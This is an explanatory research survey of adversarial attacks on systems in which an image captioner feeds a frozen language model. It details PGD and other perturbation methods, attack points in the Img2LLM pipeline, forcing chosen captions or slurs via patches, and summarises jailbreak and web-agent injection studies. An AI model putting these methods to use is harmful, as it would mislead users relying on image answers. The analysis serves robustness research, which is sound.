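# Adversarial attacks on systems that turn images into text for a frozen language model

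## How does a frozen language model answer questions about an image it never sees?

A language model takes in and produces only text. Since 2021, however, researchers have used such models to answer questions about photographs, charts and diagrams, often without changing the language model. They add another model, the captioner, which describes the picture in words, and the language model answers the question from that description. This arrangement is a caption pipeline. Its language model is frozen, meaning that its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change.

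An adversarial attack on such a system makes a small, computed change to the image so that the captioner describes it incorrectly. The language model then reasons from this false description, so its answer may be wrong even if its reasoning is sound. The damage depends on how the system produces its descriptions and how much each answer relies on them.

Researchers have mostly tested caption pipelines on visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image. *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2021) used the two datasets that recur in this literature, both built on COCO, a public collection of photographs. The questions in VQAv2 are about what is in the picture, such as the colour of a jacket or the number of giraffes. OK-VQA has 14,055 image-question pairs, which its makers filtered by hand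 so that each needs knowledge from outside the picture. For example, one pairs a photograph of a train with a question about the year this type of transport first appeared. Both datasets include several people's answers to each question, and the scoring allows partial credit. A system that answered "grocery store" earned 0.6 on a question for which most annotators had written "grocery", "supermarket" or "store".

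### Words or vectors

A system can give a language model a picture either as a caption or through a trained connector. In a trained-connector model, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), and a trained module converts these into the form the language model uses internally for words. *Hyperdimensional Cross-Modal Alignment of Frozen Language and Image Models* (2026) describes two well-known designs. BLIP-2 puts an adapter, the Q-Former, between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. LLaVA projects the image features directly into the language model's embedding space, which contains its word vectors.

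Both caption pipelines and trained-connector models such as BLIP-2 can use a frozen language model, but they differ in what they pass to it. A caption is ordinary text that anyone can read and any language model can use, whereas a connector produces vectors that people can't read and that work only with the language model it was trained for.

That training can take a lot of computing. Flamingo, a 2022 DeepMind system, adds newly trained layers to its language model. *From Images to Textual Prompts* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) puts the training at more than 500,000 hours on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Anyone who wants to replace the language model with a better one has to repeat the training.

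Captions avoid this drawback, but the language model never receives the details they leave out. Yang and colleagues cite human scores on VQAv2, where people got 40.8% with only the question, 57.5% when they also had captions, and 83.3% when they had the image itself. Captions therefore improved scores by less than half as much as the image did. These were ordinary captions, though, and one written with the question in mind might do better.

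### From PICa to Plug-and-Play VQA

Yang and colleagues built PICa, the first system to use GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model, with 175 billion parameters) on images. A captioner describes the image, and GPT-3 then receives a prompt containing an instruction, up to 16 worked examples (each with a caption, a question and a correct answer), the new caption and the new question. In one illustration from the paper, the caption mentions people with umbrellas in a snowy parking lot, and the question is about the warmest temperature at which such weather can occur. GPT-3 answers "32 degrees", combining the snow mentioned in the caption with its own knowledge of the freezing point.

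The best version of PICa scored 48.0% on OK-VQA, against 39.4% for the best earlier system, which had been trained on the whole dataset. This version added a list of object tags to the caption, asked GPT-3 each question five times with different examples, and kept the answer with the highest probability. PICa still scored 30.1% with an empty string in place of the description, so a good part of its success came from what GPT-3 had learned about the world and the kinds of questions people ask.

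On VQAv2, where such expectations help less, PICa reached 56.1%, far behind the 73.8% of a system trained on the task. For one question it got wrong, the caption described a man flying through the air on a snowboard but didn't mention the colour of his jacket. GPT-3 guessed black, but the jacket was red. It also guessed, correctly, that the walls of a bedroom were white. A reader can't tell from the answers alone which ones are guesses and which are based on the caption.

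*Plug-and-Play VQA* (Tiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that aims to capture the missing details by generating many captions of only the parts of the image relevant to the question. For a photograph of dogs, captions of the whole image mentioned "some husky dogs", and the system answered that there were two. A caption of the relevant parts began, in garbled English, with "four dogen", and the system correctly answered four. With a question-answering model of three billion parameters, accuracy on VQAv2 was 33.4% without captions, 53.5% with five captions of the whole image and 62.1% with a hundred captions of the relevant parts. An 11-billion-parameter version outperformed the 80-billion-parameter Flamingo on VQAv2, 64.8% to 56.3%, but did much worse on OK-VQA, 35.9% to 50.6%.

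These experiments used UnifiedQAv2, a specialist language model trained on text question-answering datasets. When Tiong and colleagues substituted GPT-J, a general-purpose model, accuracy on VQAv2 dropped to 28.7%, lower than UnifiedQAv2 scored without captions. A general-purpose model evidently needs some indication of the sort of answer the task calls for. PICa provided this with worked examples from an annotated dataset, and without them its score on OK-VQA fell to 17.7%.

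### Img2LLM, step by step

Guo and colleagues' system, Img2LLM (called Img2Prompt in some papers), makes the worked examples from the image itself. They illustrate it with a photograph of a man in a red shirt at a bar and a question about the man's profession.

The first step is to find out which parts of the image matter to the question. Img2LLM divides the image into patches and passes them, with the question, to BLIP, a vision-language model that can score how well an image and a text match. Inside BLIP, each word of the question spreads its attention over the patches. Attention alone is an unreliable guide, because many of these weights carry little information. Img2LLM therefore uses GradCAM, a technique for explaining the output of neural networks, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, the rate at which the match score would change if that weight changed. As Tiong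 and colleagues define it, the relevance of patch $i$ is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h,\,j} a_{hji}\,\max(g_{hji},\,0),\qquad g_{hji}=\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_{hji}}$$

where $s$ is the match score, $a_{hji}$ is the attention that word $j$ pays to patch $i$ in attention head $h$, $g_{hji}$ is the gradient of that attention weight, and $H$ is the number of heads. The sum runs over all the heads and all the words (strictly, word pieces) of the question. Negative gradients count as zero. A patch scores high if the question's words attend to it and if this attention raises the match. (Guo and colleagues print the formula with "min" in place of "max", which would favour the patches that lower the match. Since they take the technique from Plug-and-Play VQA, this is presumably a misprint.)

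Img2LLM then picks 20 patches at random, with higher-scoring patches more likely to be chosen, and gives the captioner only those. In the bar photograph, this should favour patches showing the man in red and what he is doing. Guo and colleagues explain the need for this with another picture, in which an orange boat fills the foreground and the question is about wind turbines behind it. A caption of the whole image would probably describe the boat and leave the language model without the information it needs to answer.

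The captioner, also part of BLIP, starts from the words "a picture of" and completes the sentence by top-k sampling. At each position it picks at random among the k most probable next words, in proportion to their probabilities. Plug-and-Play VQA set k to 50. Img2LLM repeats the procedure until it has 100 captions. The randomness is meant to make the captions cover more of the picture, whereas beam search, a common alternative that looks for the most probable whole sentence, tends to produce the same dull caption again and again. The randomness might also make the captions harder for an attacker to predict. For the bar, one caption reads "a man in red shirt at a bar making drinks". Others are clumsier and describe the man as "making a wine tasting" or "serving a bar".

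Img2LLM then filters the captions, discarding any that repeats part of another and any that scores below 0.5 when BLIP compares it with the image patches it was generated from. The wine tasting caption passed this filter. Filtering by match score raised accuracy on VQAv2 from 58.1% to 59.5%, but it also removed some correct answers. The answer hit rate, which measures how often the right answer appears in the generated examples, fell from 0.821 to 0.804.

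A parser extracts phrases that could serve as answers from the remaining captions. These can be nouns, verbs, adjectives, numbers, "yes" or "no", and in the bar example they include "a man" and "a bar". A question generator then uses each candidate answer and its source caption to write a matching question. The generator is a version of the language model T5 that Guo and colleagues trained on five text-only datasets. For "a bar", it produced "where is a man in a red shirt making drinks?"

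The prompt has limited room, so Img2LLM selects which question-answer pairs and captions to include. It counts how often each candidate answer occurs in the captions and generates one question for each of the 30 most frequent. It also includes one caption for each of the 30 least frequent candidates, so that the captions add information missing from the question-answer pairs. The candidates that occur most often in the captions are therefore the most likely to reach the language model as answers in worked examples.

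The prompt contains an instruction, then all the captions, then all the question-answer pairs, and finally the real question. For the man in red, the language model answered "bartender", a word that appears in none of the captions or pairs that Guo and colleagues print for this image. The model inferred it from mentions of a man, a bar and some drinks. If the text had mentioned a stove and pans instead, the answer would presumably have been different. The model cannot check the captions against the photograph.

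Guo and colleagues measured what each part of the prompt contributes, using the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, Meta's open language model. They tested on the 214,354 validation questions of VQAv2 and the 5,046 test questions of OK-VQA.

| Contents of the prompt, besides the question | VQAv2 (%) | OK-VQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 18.1 | 3.3 |
| Instruction and captions | 46.1 | 23.5 |
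| Instruction and question-answer pairs | 57.9 | 41.1 |
| Instruction, captions and question-answer pairs | 59.5 | 41.8 |

The question-answer pairs account for most of the improvement, and adding captions to them helps little. The captioner still matters because the pairs also come from captions. But the pairs help partly by showing the model how to do the task. When Guo and colleagues used pairs from other images, the scores were 52.9% on VQAv2 and 35.9% on OK-VQA. If the captions stayed in the prompt for that test, as they seem to have done, irrelevant pairs account for about half of the gain over captions alone on VQAv2 and about two thirds on OK-VQA. The rest comes from what the pairs convey about the image. GPT-J scored 28.7% on VQAv2 in Plug-and-Play VQA and 56.4% with Img2LLM's prompts.

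The largest OPT model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 60.6% on VQAv2 and 45.6% on OK-VQA. Both the model and its scores are now outdated, but the ablation is still useful to anyone who studies attacks because it shows how little a frozen model can do without the generated text.

### Captioners for strong reasoners

By 2025 both parts of the pipeline had improved. The captioner was usually a vision-language model such as Qwen2.5-VL, which has its own trained connector, so attacks on trained-connector models can also work on the captioner. The language model was often a reasoner, which works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers.

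In *Be My Eyes*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paired a seven-billion-parameter captioner, which they call the perceiver, with DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoner that they left unchanged. DeepSeek-R1 generates questions about the image, the captioner generates replies, and after at most five turns the captioner outputs the final answer. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical problems with diagrams and charts, DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.1% from the questions alone and 72.7% with the captioner. GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal model of 2024, scored 65.6%. The pair also scored higher than GPT-4o on MathVision, a set of competition problems, by 48.5% to 36.4%, but DeepSeek-R1 had already scored 42.6% there without any image, so this result is weaker evidence that the descriptions help. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, the pair scored 67.4%, slightly below GPT-4o's 68.3%.

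Most of the benefit came from the first description, and the conversation that followed added little. With GPT-4 as the reasoner, the system scored 64.0% on MMMU with a single exchange and 64.6% with the full dialogue.

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-Modal Reasoning*, trained a captioner by rewarding captions that led a text-only reasoner to the right answer. At first the captioner earned rewards by writing solutions instead of descriptions, so they added a penalty. Their system, RAPID, doesn't rely on captions alone, because the reasoner also receives the captioner's tentative solution when it answers questions. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 42.0% by itself. Passing its output to the text-only Qwen3-8B raised the average to 47.5%, and training the captioner raised it to 53.2%.

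Plain captions give more mixed results. In *Vision Matters*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, working from captions by a Qwen vision-language model, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, working from the images. The text-only model won on MathVision, 28.5 to 25.4, and lost on MathVista, 56.7 to 65.4. Li and colleagues emphasize the win, arguing that a caption holds less information than the image, so a vision-language model that does worse than a captioned language model must be using the image poorly. In *Caption This, Reason That*, Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025) similarly found that vision-language models that struggled with images did markedly better when they worked from their own captions of those images.

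Gou and colleagues give a practical reason to keep the reasoner separate, even though models that take images directly are widely available. Language models improve quickly, and a caption pipeline can adopt a new one immediately, whereas a trained-connector model has to repeat its expensive alignment. They trained their captioner with one reasoner and found that the gains carried over to others. Training the 7-billion-parameter captioner cost about $250.

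Freezing the language model also avoids the risk that multimodal training will weaken its existing skills. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026), LLaVA does consistently worse on text-only exam questions than Vicuna, the language model inside it. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on multimodal data lowered scores on two text-only mathematics benchmarks.

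The design is still in use. In *Platonic Reasoning* (November 2026), the text-only model gpt-oss-120b answers VQAv2 questions by reading captions. *Read Before You Use* (November 2026) tests captions as a replacement for the stored images in a vision-language model's memory, and prompts for a description fit for "someone who cannot see it". Some web agents, which act on pages as well as answer questions about them, also rely on captions.

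All of these systems inherit the captioner's mistakes. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, kept one text-only reasoner fixed and varied the size of the captioner. Accuracy was 66.1% with captions from a 3-billion-parameter model, 70.4% at 7 billion, 75.1% at 32 billion and 75.3% at 72 billion. The nine-point difference comes from the descriptions alone, and nobody was trying to corrupt them. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in their own system on a harder version of MMMU. The captioner and reasoner together got a sizeable group of questions wrong that GPT-4o answered correctly from the image, often because the captioner had misperceived something or described it badly. The reasoner could ask for clarification, but the reply came from the same captioner.

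## Where can an attacker intervene, and what does the text step change?

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, wants and may alter. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) applies this scheme to models that produce text from images. A white-box attacker has the attacked model's weights, while a black-box attacker sees at most its outputs. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to cause any wrong caption or answer, while in a targeted attack, the attacker tries to cause one chosen in advance.

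An attacker may know more about one component of a caption pipeline than another. The captioner is often a public model even when the language model is only available through a company's interface, so the attacker may have the captioner's weights but not the language model's.

Who supplies the image also matters. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, distinguish a malicious user, who wants to make a model misbehave, from a malicious third party, whose content reaches an honest user's model. The third party is the greater worry for question answering, because the attack misleads the person asking. This attacker controls the image but not the question or the prompt, and usually has to prepare the image before anyone asks a question. The change to the image must also go unnoticed, so most studies limit its size.

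### The perturbation budget and projected gradient descent

The usual limit applies to every pixel separately. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one, the attacker must keep

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_j |x'_j-x_j|\le\epsilon$$

where $j$ runs over all the colour values in the image and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each one move by at most eight levels. Other limits are possible. Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, changes only 7 of an image's 577 patches and gets the chosen caption from transformer captioners in 94–96% of cases.

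Within the budget, the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits to Madry and colleagues. The attacker first picks a loss $J$, a number that measures how badly the model does. For a captioner this can be the negative log-probability of the correct caption $y$, added up word by word:

$$J(x)=-\sum_{l}\log p(y_l\mid y_{<l},x)$$

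The attacker then repeats the following update many times:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{t}))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which each colour value must change to raise the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then pulls any value that has left the budget back within it. For a targeted attack, $y$ is the caption the attacker wants, and a minus sign replaces the plus so that the loss falls.

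If a pixel's red value was originally 120 and the budget is eight levels, the value may range from 112 to 128. If earlier steps have brought it to 127 and the gradient is now +0.002, a step of three raises it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient were −0.002 instead, the step would lower the value to 124, which needs no correction.

### Five points of attack

An attacker who alters the image given to Img2LLM can affect five steps, though only the first three handle the image itself.

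| Step | What carries it out | Result if the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Patch selection | BLIP, matching the image with the question | The captions describe the wrong part of the picture |
| Caption writing | BLIP, as captioner | The captions omit true content or add false content |
| Caption filtering | BLIP, matching the image with each caption | False captions stay and true ones disappear |
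| Answer extraction | A parser, word counts and a question generator | False candidates become worked examples |
| Final prompt | A fixed template and the frozen language model | The language model answers from false text |

Patch selection by itself seems a weak target. When Guo and colleagues gave the captioner the whole image instead of 20 selected patches, accuracy on OK-VQA fell only from 41.8% to 39.8%. Making the selection useless would therefore lower accuracy by about two points. Steering it towards misleading patches might do more damage, but the selection depends on a question the attacker may not know. The relevance score is also computed from a gradient, so an attacker using PGD to steer the selection has to differentiate twice.

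Caption writing matters more, but an attacker has to shift the captioner's output in general, because spoiling a few captions won't achieve much. Img2LLM still scored 38.3% on OK-VQA with only 10 captions per image instead of 100.

The filter can help an attacker as well as hinder one. If a perturbation pushes the match scores of true captions below the threshold, the filter drops them from the prompt, and the attacker doesn't need to introduce false ones.

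Answer extraction works on text alone, so the attacker can reach it only through the captions. A false object that appears in only two of a hundred captions can still enter the prompt, because Img2LLM includes captions for the rarest candidates. Repeating a single false sentence is less useful, since the system drops captions contained in others and would presumably keep one copy. The final prompt instructs the language model to "reason the answers of question according to the contexts", and the contexts are the captions.

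Using BLIP for the first three steps is a weakness in the design. *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a single network with several modes. The modes that write and score captions share most of their weights during pretraining, and both work from the same kind of image features. An attacker can therefore look for a single perturbation that makes BLIP likely to write a false caption and to score it as a good match. An attacker who has the weights can do this just by adding the match score to the loss.

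Li and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem without an attacker. They used one copy of BLIP to write captions for web images and another to reject bad ones. When they fine-tuned the two copies separately, the filter rejected 25% of the texts. When the copies shared weights, it rejected 8%, and models trained on the resulting data did worse. They attribute this mainly to "confirmation bias", where the filter tended to accept the captioner's mistakes. Separate fine-tuning reduces this bias, but both copies still start from the same pretrained model and, in an attack, both receive the same altered image. If the filter came from an unrelated model, the attacker would have to fool two different networks.

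### Why gradients stop at the words

In a trained-connector model, an attacker with the weights can calculate how each pixel affects the answer, because every step from pixels to answer is smooth. Turning the image into a caption adds a step that isn't smooth. Suppose the captioner gives "shirt" a probability of 0.6 and "dress" 0.4, and always picks the likelier word. A small change to the image that moves these to 0.55 and 0.45 leaves the caption unchanged, so the language model gives the same answer, and the gradient of the answer with respect to the pixels is zero. When "dress" overtakes "shirt", the caption changes abruptly, and the gradient doesn't exist at that point.

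Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call such missing or incorrect gradients "shattered" and warn against relying on them for protection. They examined nine defences for image classifiers and found that seven depended on shattered or otherwise unusable gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. One of their methods runs the system normally but substitutes a smooth approximation for the broken step when calculating the gradient. For a caption, the attacker could replace the chosen word with an average of all the word vectors, weighted by each word's probability. In Img2LLM, the approximation would also have to cover the filter, the parser, the word counts and the question generator.

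The simplest way around the break is to attack the captioner alone. The attacker picks a false caption likely to produce the desired answer and uses PGD to make the captioner write it. Because the caption is ordinary text, the attacker can test candidates on any language model before altering the image. The attack requires the captioner's weights or a sufficiently similar surrogate model.

An attacker can also target the image encoder, altering a picture so that its features resemble those of something else. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) describes attacks on trained-connector models that needed only the vision encoder, which is often public, and not the language model's weights. The same approach suits a captioner built on a public encoder. An attacker without any weights can submit many slightly different images and estimate from the replies which changes help. A pipeline that returns only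 a short answer such as "bartender" gives this attacker little information, because most small changes to the image will leave the answer the same.

### Averaging over randomness

Img2LLM's random choices create another difficulty. A perturbation that works for one set of 20 patches may fail for the next set. Athalye and colleagues assume that a white-box attacker knows how a system makes its random choices but not how any particular draw will turn out. The attacker's answer is to average. If $t$ is one random choice of patches and $T$ the distribution it comes from, then

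$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,J(t(x))=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x J(t(x))\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x J(t_i(x))$$

The attacker draws $n$ sets of patches, calculates the gradient for each, and uses the mean gradient in the PGD update. If three draws give gradients of +0.4, −0.1 and +0.3 for one pixel, the mean is +0.2 and the update raises the pixel's value. An attacker who used only the second draw would have wrongly lowered it.

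*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced this technique, Expectation over Transformation, and used it to make 3D-printed objects that an image classifier assigned to a chosen wrong class from many angles and under different lighting. A third party who doesn't know the question could average over likely questions in the same way. This takes more computing time, since each step needs $n$ gradients instead of one.

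The equality above holds only if $T$ doesn't depend on the image. In Img2LLM, $T$ does depend on it, because changing the pixels changes the relevance scores the system uses to draw patches. An attacker could hold the scores fixed during each step and recalculate them for the next, but the average would then be an approximation. The random choice of words is less of an obstacle, because an attacker with the captioner's weights can compute the exact probability of any chosen caption and raise it without sampling captions.

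### Is a caption safer than a vector?

The argument for captions is that they pass only words to the language model. A connector can also pass vectors that correspond to no word, and an attacker can tune these almost continuously. To measure how much this helps, Carlini and colleagues tried to make chat models produce toxic phrases, and counted an attack as successful if the phrase appeared in the output. Against Vicuna, a text-only model, the better of two automated text attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time, even when it could control 30 words or word pieces. Against LLaVA and two other trained-connector models, PGD on the image succeeded every time. They did not tightly limit how much the image could change, but the changes needed were small.

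Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, found a similar contrast without any computed perturbations. They gave five trained-connector models harmful requests accompanied by harmless pictures. Four of the five answered harmlessly only about 20% of the time. When the pictures were removed, nearly all the answers were harmless. The researchers then had each model replace the image with a caption whenever it judged its own first answer unsafe. On a benchmark whose images carry the harmful part of the request, this raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers from 32.1% to 86.4%. The new prompt also asked for a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL" answer. Some of the gain must come from the new prompt, because the same requests in plain text scored only 81.9%.

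These results concern jailbreaks, in which the attacker wants a model to say what its training discourages. Even for jailbreaks, the evidence that models resist text attacks is weaker than it looks. Carlini and colleagues tested their text attacks on puzzles with known solutions, and the better attack solved only 11.1% of them, so its failure against Vicuna is little evidence that Vicuna is robust. They predicted that stronger text attacks would succeed, and other researchers have since found prompts that make aligned models produce chosen outputs. An attacker on a caption pipeline would still have to get the captioner to write such a prompt, which is presumably harder than typing it directly.

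An attacker can mislead a language model with a false description without jailbreaking it. A caption such as "A man at a stove" contains nothing for the model to refuse, and a frozen model that receives only text can't check the caption against the image. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) show how much that check can help. They attacked web agents whose language model, GPT-4o, received both screenshots and captions from a public captioner. The attackers' text got into 92% of the captions, but the agents carried out the attackers' goal in only 31% of cases. When GPT-4o also captioned each image itself and overrode the supplied caption if the two disagreed, the attack almost never worked.

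The public captioner also gave the attackers weights they could use to build their attack. They had no such weights for agents without captions, where a different attack succeeded 10% of the time. The two attacks aren't directly comparable, but the result shows how a text step can add risk when its captioner is easier to attack than the model behind it. For question answering, where the harm is a wrong answer, this risk seems to matter more than the protection captions give against jailbreaks, because an attacker can still mislead the language model about what the picture shows.

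### Erasing and planting

A false description can do damage by leaving out what is in the picture or by adding something that isn't. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, produced both effects in OpenFlamingo, a trained-connector model. An untargeted attack with a budget of 4/255 changed the caption "A group of giraffes in a zoo" to "spider web" repeated over and over, with no mention of the giraffes. A targeted attack with the same budget made the model output "Please reset your password" for every image tested.

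Erasing the correct caption is easier than forcing a chosen sentence. In a test on 100 images with a budget of 1/255, a PGD-type attack lowered the captions' score for agreement with human captions to 73.9 after one step and 38.6 after ten. The targeted attack never produced the chosen sentence in ten steps, but it succeeded on 56% of the images with 500 steps and 83% with 5,000. Longer messages were also harder to produce. With 500 steps at 1/255, the password message appeared for about half the images, while a longer false claim about vaccination appeared for only 4%.

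When an attacker erases a detail from the caption in a caption pipeline, the language model has to guess it, and sometimes it guesses correctly. PICa correctly guessed that the bedroom walls were white, so erasing every reference to the walls would have gained an attacker nothing on that question. Planting "a bedroom with green walls" in the caption would probably have changed the answer. Planting false details can therefore push accuracy below the level of blind guessing, but it is harder than erasing and requires some idea of what the user will ask.

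## How is a captioner made to describe something that is not there?

An attacker who has the captioner's weights can choose a false caption and then search for a change to the image that makes the captioner write it. In this targeted attack, the attacker adjusts the pixels to raise the sum of the log-probabilities of the caption's words. The captioner computes each word's probability from the image and the words before it. The attacker takes those earlier words from the false caption instead of letting the captioner pick them, so the calculation contains no discrete choice between words and the gradient can reach the pixels.

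Suppose the false caption starts "a man cooking" and the captioner currently gives the three words probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. Their losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61, so "cooking" accounts for 85% of the total loss. If the attack raises its probability to 0.6, its loss falls to 0.51.

An untargeted attack raises the loss of the correct caption instead. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) defines both targeted and untargeted attacks this way for LLaVA, a trained-connector model, with the user's prompt as a further input. The untargeted loss has no upper limit, so an attacker can raise it greatly by making a single word very improbable. It also doesn't reward readable sentences. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) ran an untargeted attack on a captioner in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output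 Learning*. The new captions were ungrammatical, and the researchers concluded that it made no sense to count successes. A garbled caption can still do harm in a caption pipeline, because it erases the true details.

### Forcing a whole sentence

The first attack on a neural captioner, according to its makers, was Show-and-Fool, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) describe in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*. Its main victim was Show-and-Tell, in which a convolutional network turns the image into features and a recurrent network writes the caption from them. Instead of a fixed perturbation budget, the attack has a penalty on the size of the change:

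$$\min_{\delta}\; c\cdot L(x+\delta)+\|\delta\|_2^2$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image $x$, $L$ is the attack loss, and $c$ weights the attack's success against keeping the change small. Chen and colleagues started with $c=1$, repeatedly multiplied it by ten until the attack worked, and then searched for a smaller value that still worked. For each value they ran 1,000 steps of Adam, a standard optimizer.

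Their main results use a variant of the loss. A captioner that always picks the highest-scoring word doesn't need to find the target word very probable, only more probable than any other. If $z_t^{(k)}$ is the score of word $k$ at position $t$, before the captioner converts scores into probabilities, and $y_t$ is the target word, the loss is

$$L=\sum_t \max\Big(-\kappa,\ \max_{k\neq y_t} z_t^{(k)}-z_t^{(y_t)}\Big)$$

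Once a target word outscores its rival by the margin $\kappa$, its term in the loss stops changing, and the optimizer works on the words that have not reached the margin. If the margin is 1 and the rival scores 5, for example, the target word needs to score at least 6.

On 1,000 COCO images, the attack made Show-and-Tell produce the exact target caption 95.8% of the time. For example, the model captioned a photograph of a stop sign "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed". The changes to the images were too small to see. Many of the failed attempts still produced captions close to the target.

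The attack assumed full access to the encoder and the decoder. Each target was a caption that Show-and-Tell had generated for another photograph, so the model could certainly produce it. Chen and colleagues chose such targets because a captioner can't produce kinds of sentence that it never learned. Xu and colleagues later tried passive sentences and relative clauses as targets on three captioners. Only one captioner produced the passive sentence, and none produced the relative clause. This was a small test on old models, but it suggests that a false caption should resemble the captioner's usual output.

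The 95.8% also depends on searching for the trade-off constant $c$. Xu and colleagues reran the attack on the same type of captioner with $c$ fixed and got 52% or 66%, depending on the loss. Chaturvedi and Garain (2019), in *Mimic and Fool*, used the original code and got 95.1%. Fixing $c$ probably explains much of the difference. When Xu and colleagues tested their own attack on another captioner, Show-Attend-and-Tell, a hundredfold increase in the penalty on the size of the change cut the success rate from 99% to 41%.

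### Fixing only the words that matter

An attacker may need only one or two false words to mislead a question-answering system, so Chen and colleagues also tried to plant keywords anywhere in the caption. For each keyword, the attack finds the position where the word is closest to being the captioner's top choice and alters the image to make it the top choice there. Two keywords may fit best at the same position, since a caption can start "A dog" or "A cat" but not both, so the loss excludes any position where another keyword is already the top choice. The attack planted one keyword in 97.1% of cases and three in 96.0%. With the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", the captioner described a picture of a cake as "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee", supplying the other words itself.

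Xu and colleagues fixed the words at certain positions in the target caption and left the rest free. The probability of such a partial caption is the sum of the probabilities of every way to fill the gaps, and there are too many ways to compute them all. One of their two methods considers only the three most likely words for each gap. The other fills the gaps with its current best guess, then increases the resulting caption's margin over the highest-scoring alternative.

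Leaving words in the target caption free made the attack harder, because each free word makes the words after it less certain and the attacker still has to get those right. On Show-Attend-and-Tell, the first method succeeded on 99% of complete captions, 92% with one free word, 76% with two and 56% with three. The second method did better with three free words, at 75%.

Both methods did much worse on Show-and-Tell, where the first produced only 44% of complete captions. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the decoder's design. Show-and-Tell's decoder receives the image features once, before the first word, while Show-Attend-and-Tell's receives them at every word. The image therefore has less influence on later words in Show-and-Tell, and success fell with each word position. Modern captioners such as BLIP use the image at every word, which on this evidence gives an attacker more control.

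### One pattern for every image

These attacks compute a separate change for each photograph. CaptionFool, which Parekh published in March 2026, instead computes one pattern for a target and adds it to any image. The attacker needs the captioner's weights but not its training data.

To choose where to place the pattern, the attack runs the captioner on a small set of photographs, finds the patches that receive the most attention in each, and keeps the positions that come up most often. It then adjusts the pattern for 150 steps to raise the log-probability of the target caption over the whole set at once. The loss also includes a lightly weighted term that acts on the captioner's attention. Parekh built the patterns using 20 photographs from the Flickr collection and tested them on 50 unrelated images from COCO.

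With seven patches, the average success rate was 94% for inoffensive words, 96% for insults and 95% for slang slurs that word filters tend to miss. The 96% is the published average, but the figures for individual insults average 93%. With five patches, the average for inoffensive words was 84%. With three patches, the attack was unreliable, and two of the insults never appeared.

These rates are for single terms, not arbitrary sentences. Every target caption was "a picture of a" followed by the chosen term. In one published example, the term was "bottle" and the resulting caption was "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", which suggests that an attack counted as successful if the term appeared. That is still enough to insert a false object into a caption used for question answering. The vocabulary was also less restricted than in the earlier work. Parekh describes the inoffensive words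 as absent from COCO's captions, but this is very unlikely for "cake" and "bottle", which are both COCO object categories. However, "embonpoint", an old word for plumpness, also appeared in 94% of cases.

Seven patches of 16 by 16 pixels cover only about 1.2% of the image, but they are visible. The method CaptionFool builds on does not limit how much a pixel inside a patch may change, so the patches look like squares of noise that could pass for a damaged file or a faulty sensor. Parekh also tried spreading the change over the whole picture, which looks more natural but required altering between a fifth and a third of all pixels. With 20% of pixels altered, "balloon" appeared in 76% of captions and one slur in only 6%. With 35% altered, the rates were 98% and 84%.

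Parekh tested only one captioner, BLIP. The result is directly relevant to Img2LLM, which takes its captions from BLIP and is distributed in the same code library, but Parekh attacked the captioner alone, not a complete pipeline. It is not known whether the patterns work on newer captioners such as BLIP-2.

### When the attacker has only the encoder

Many captioners use a public image encoder with a private or modified text decoder. The decoder receives the picture only as the encoder's features. If two images have the same features, the decoder must treat them alike, whatever its design. An attacker can therefore ignore the decoder and solve

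$$\min_{\delta}\;\|f(x+\delta)-f(x')\|_2^2$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $x$ the picture to alter and $x'$ a picture of what the attacker wants described.

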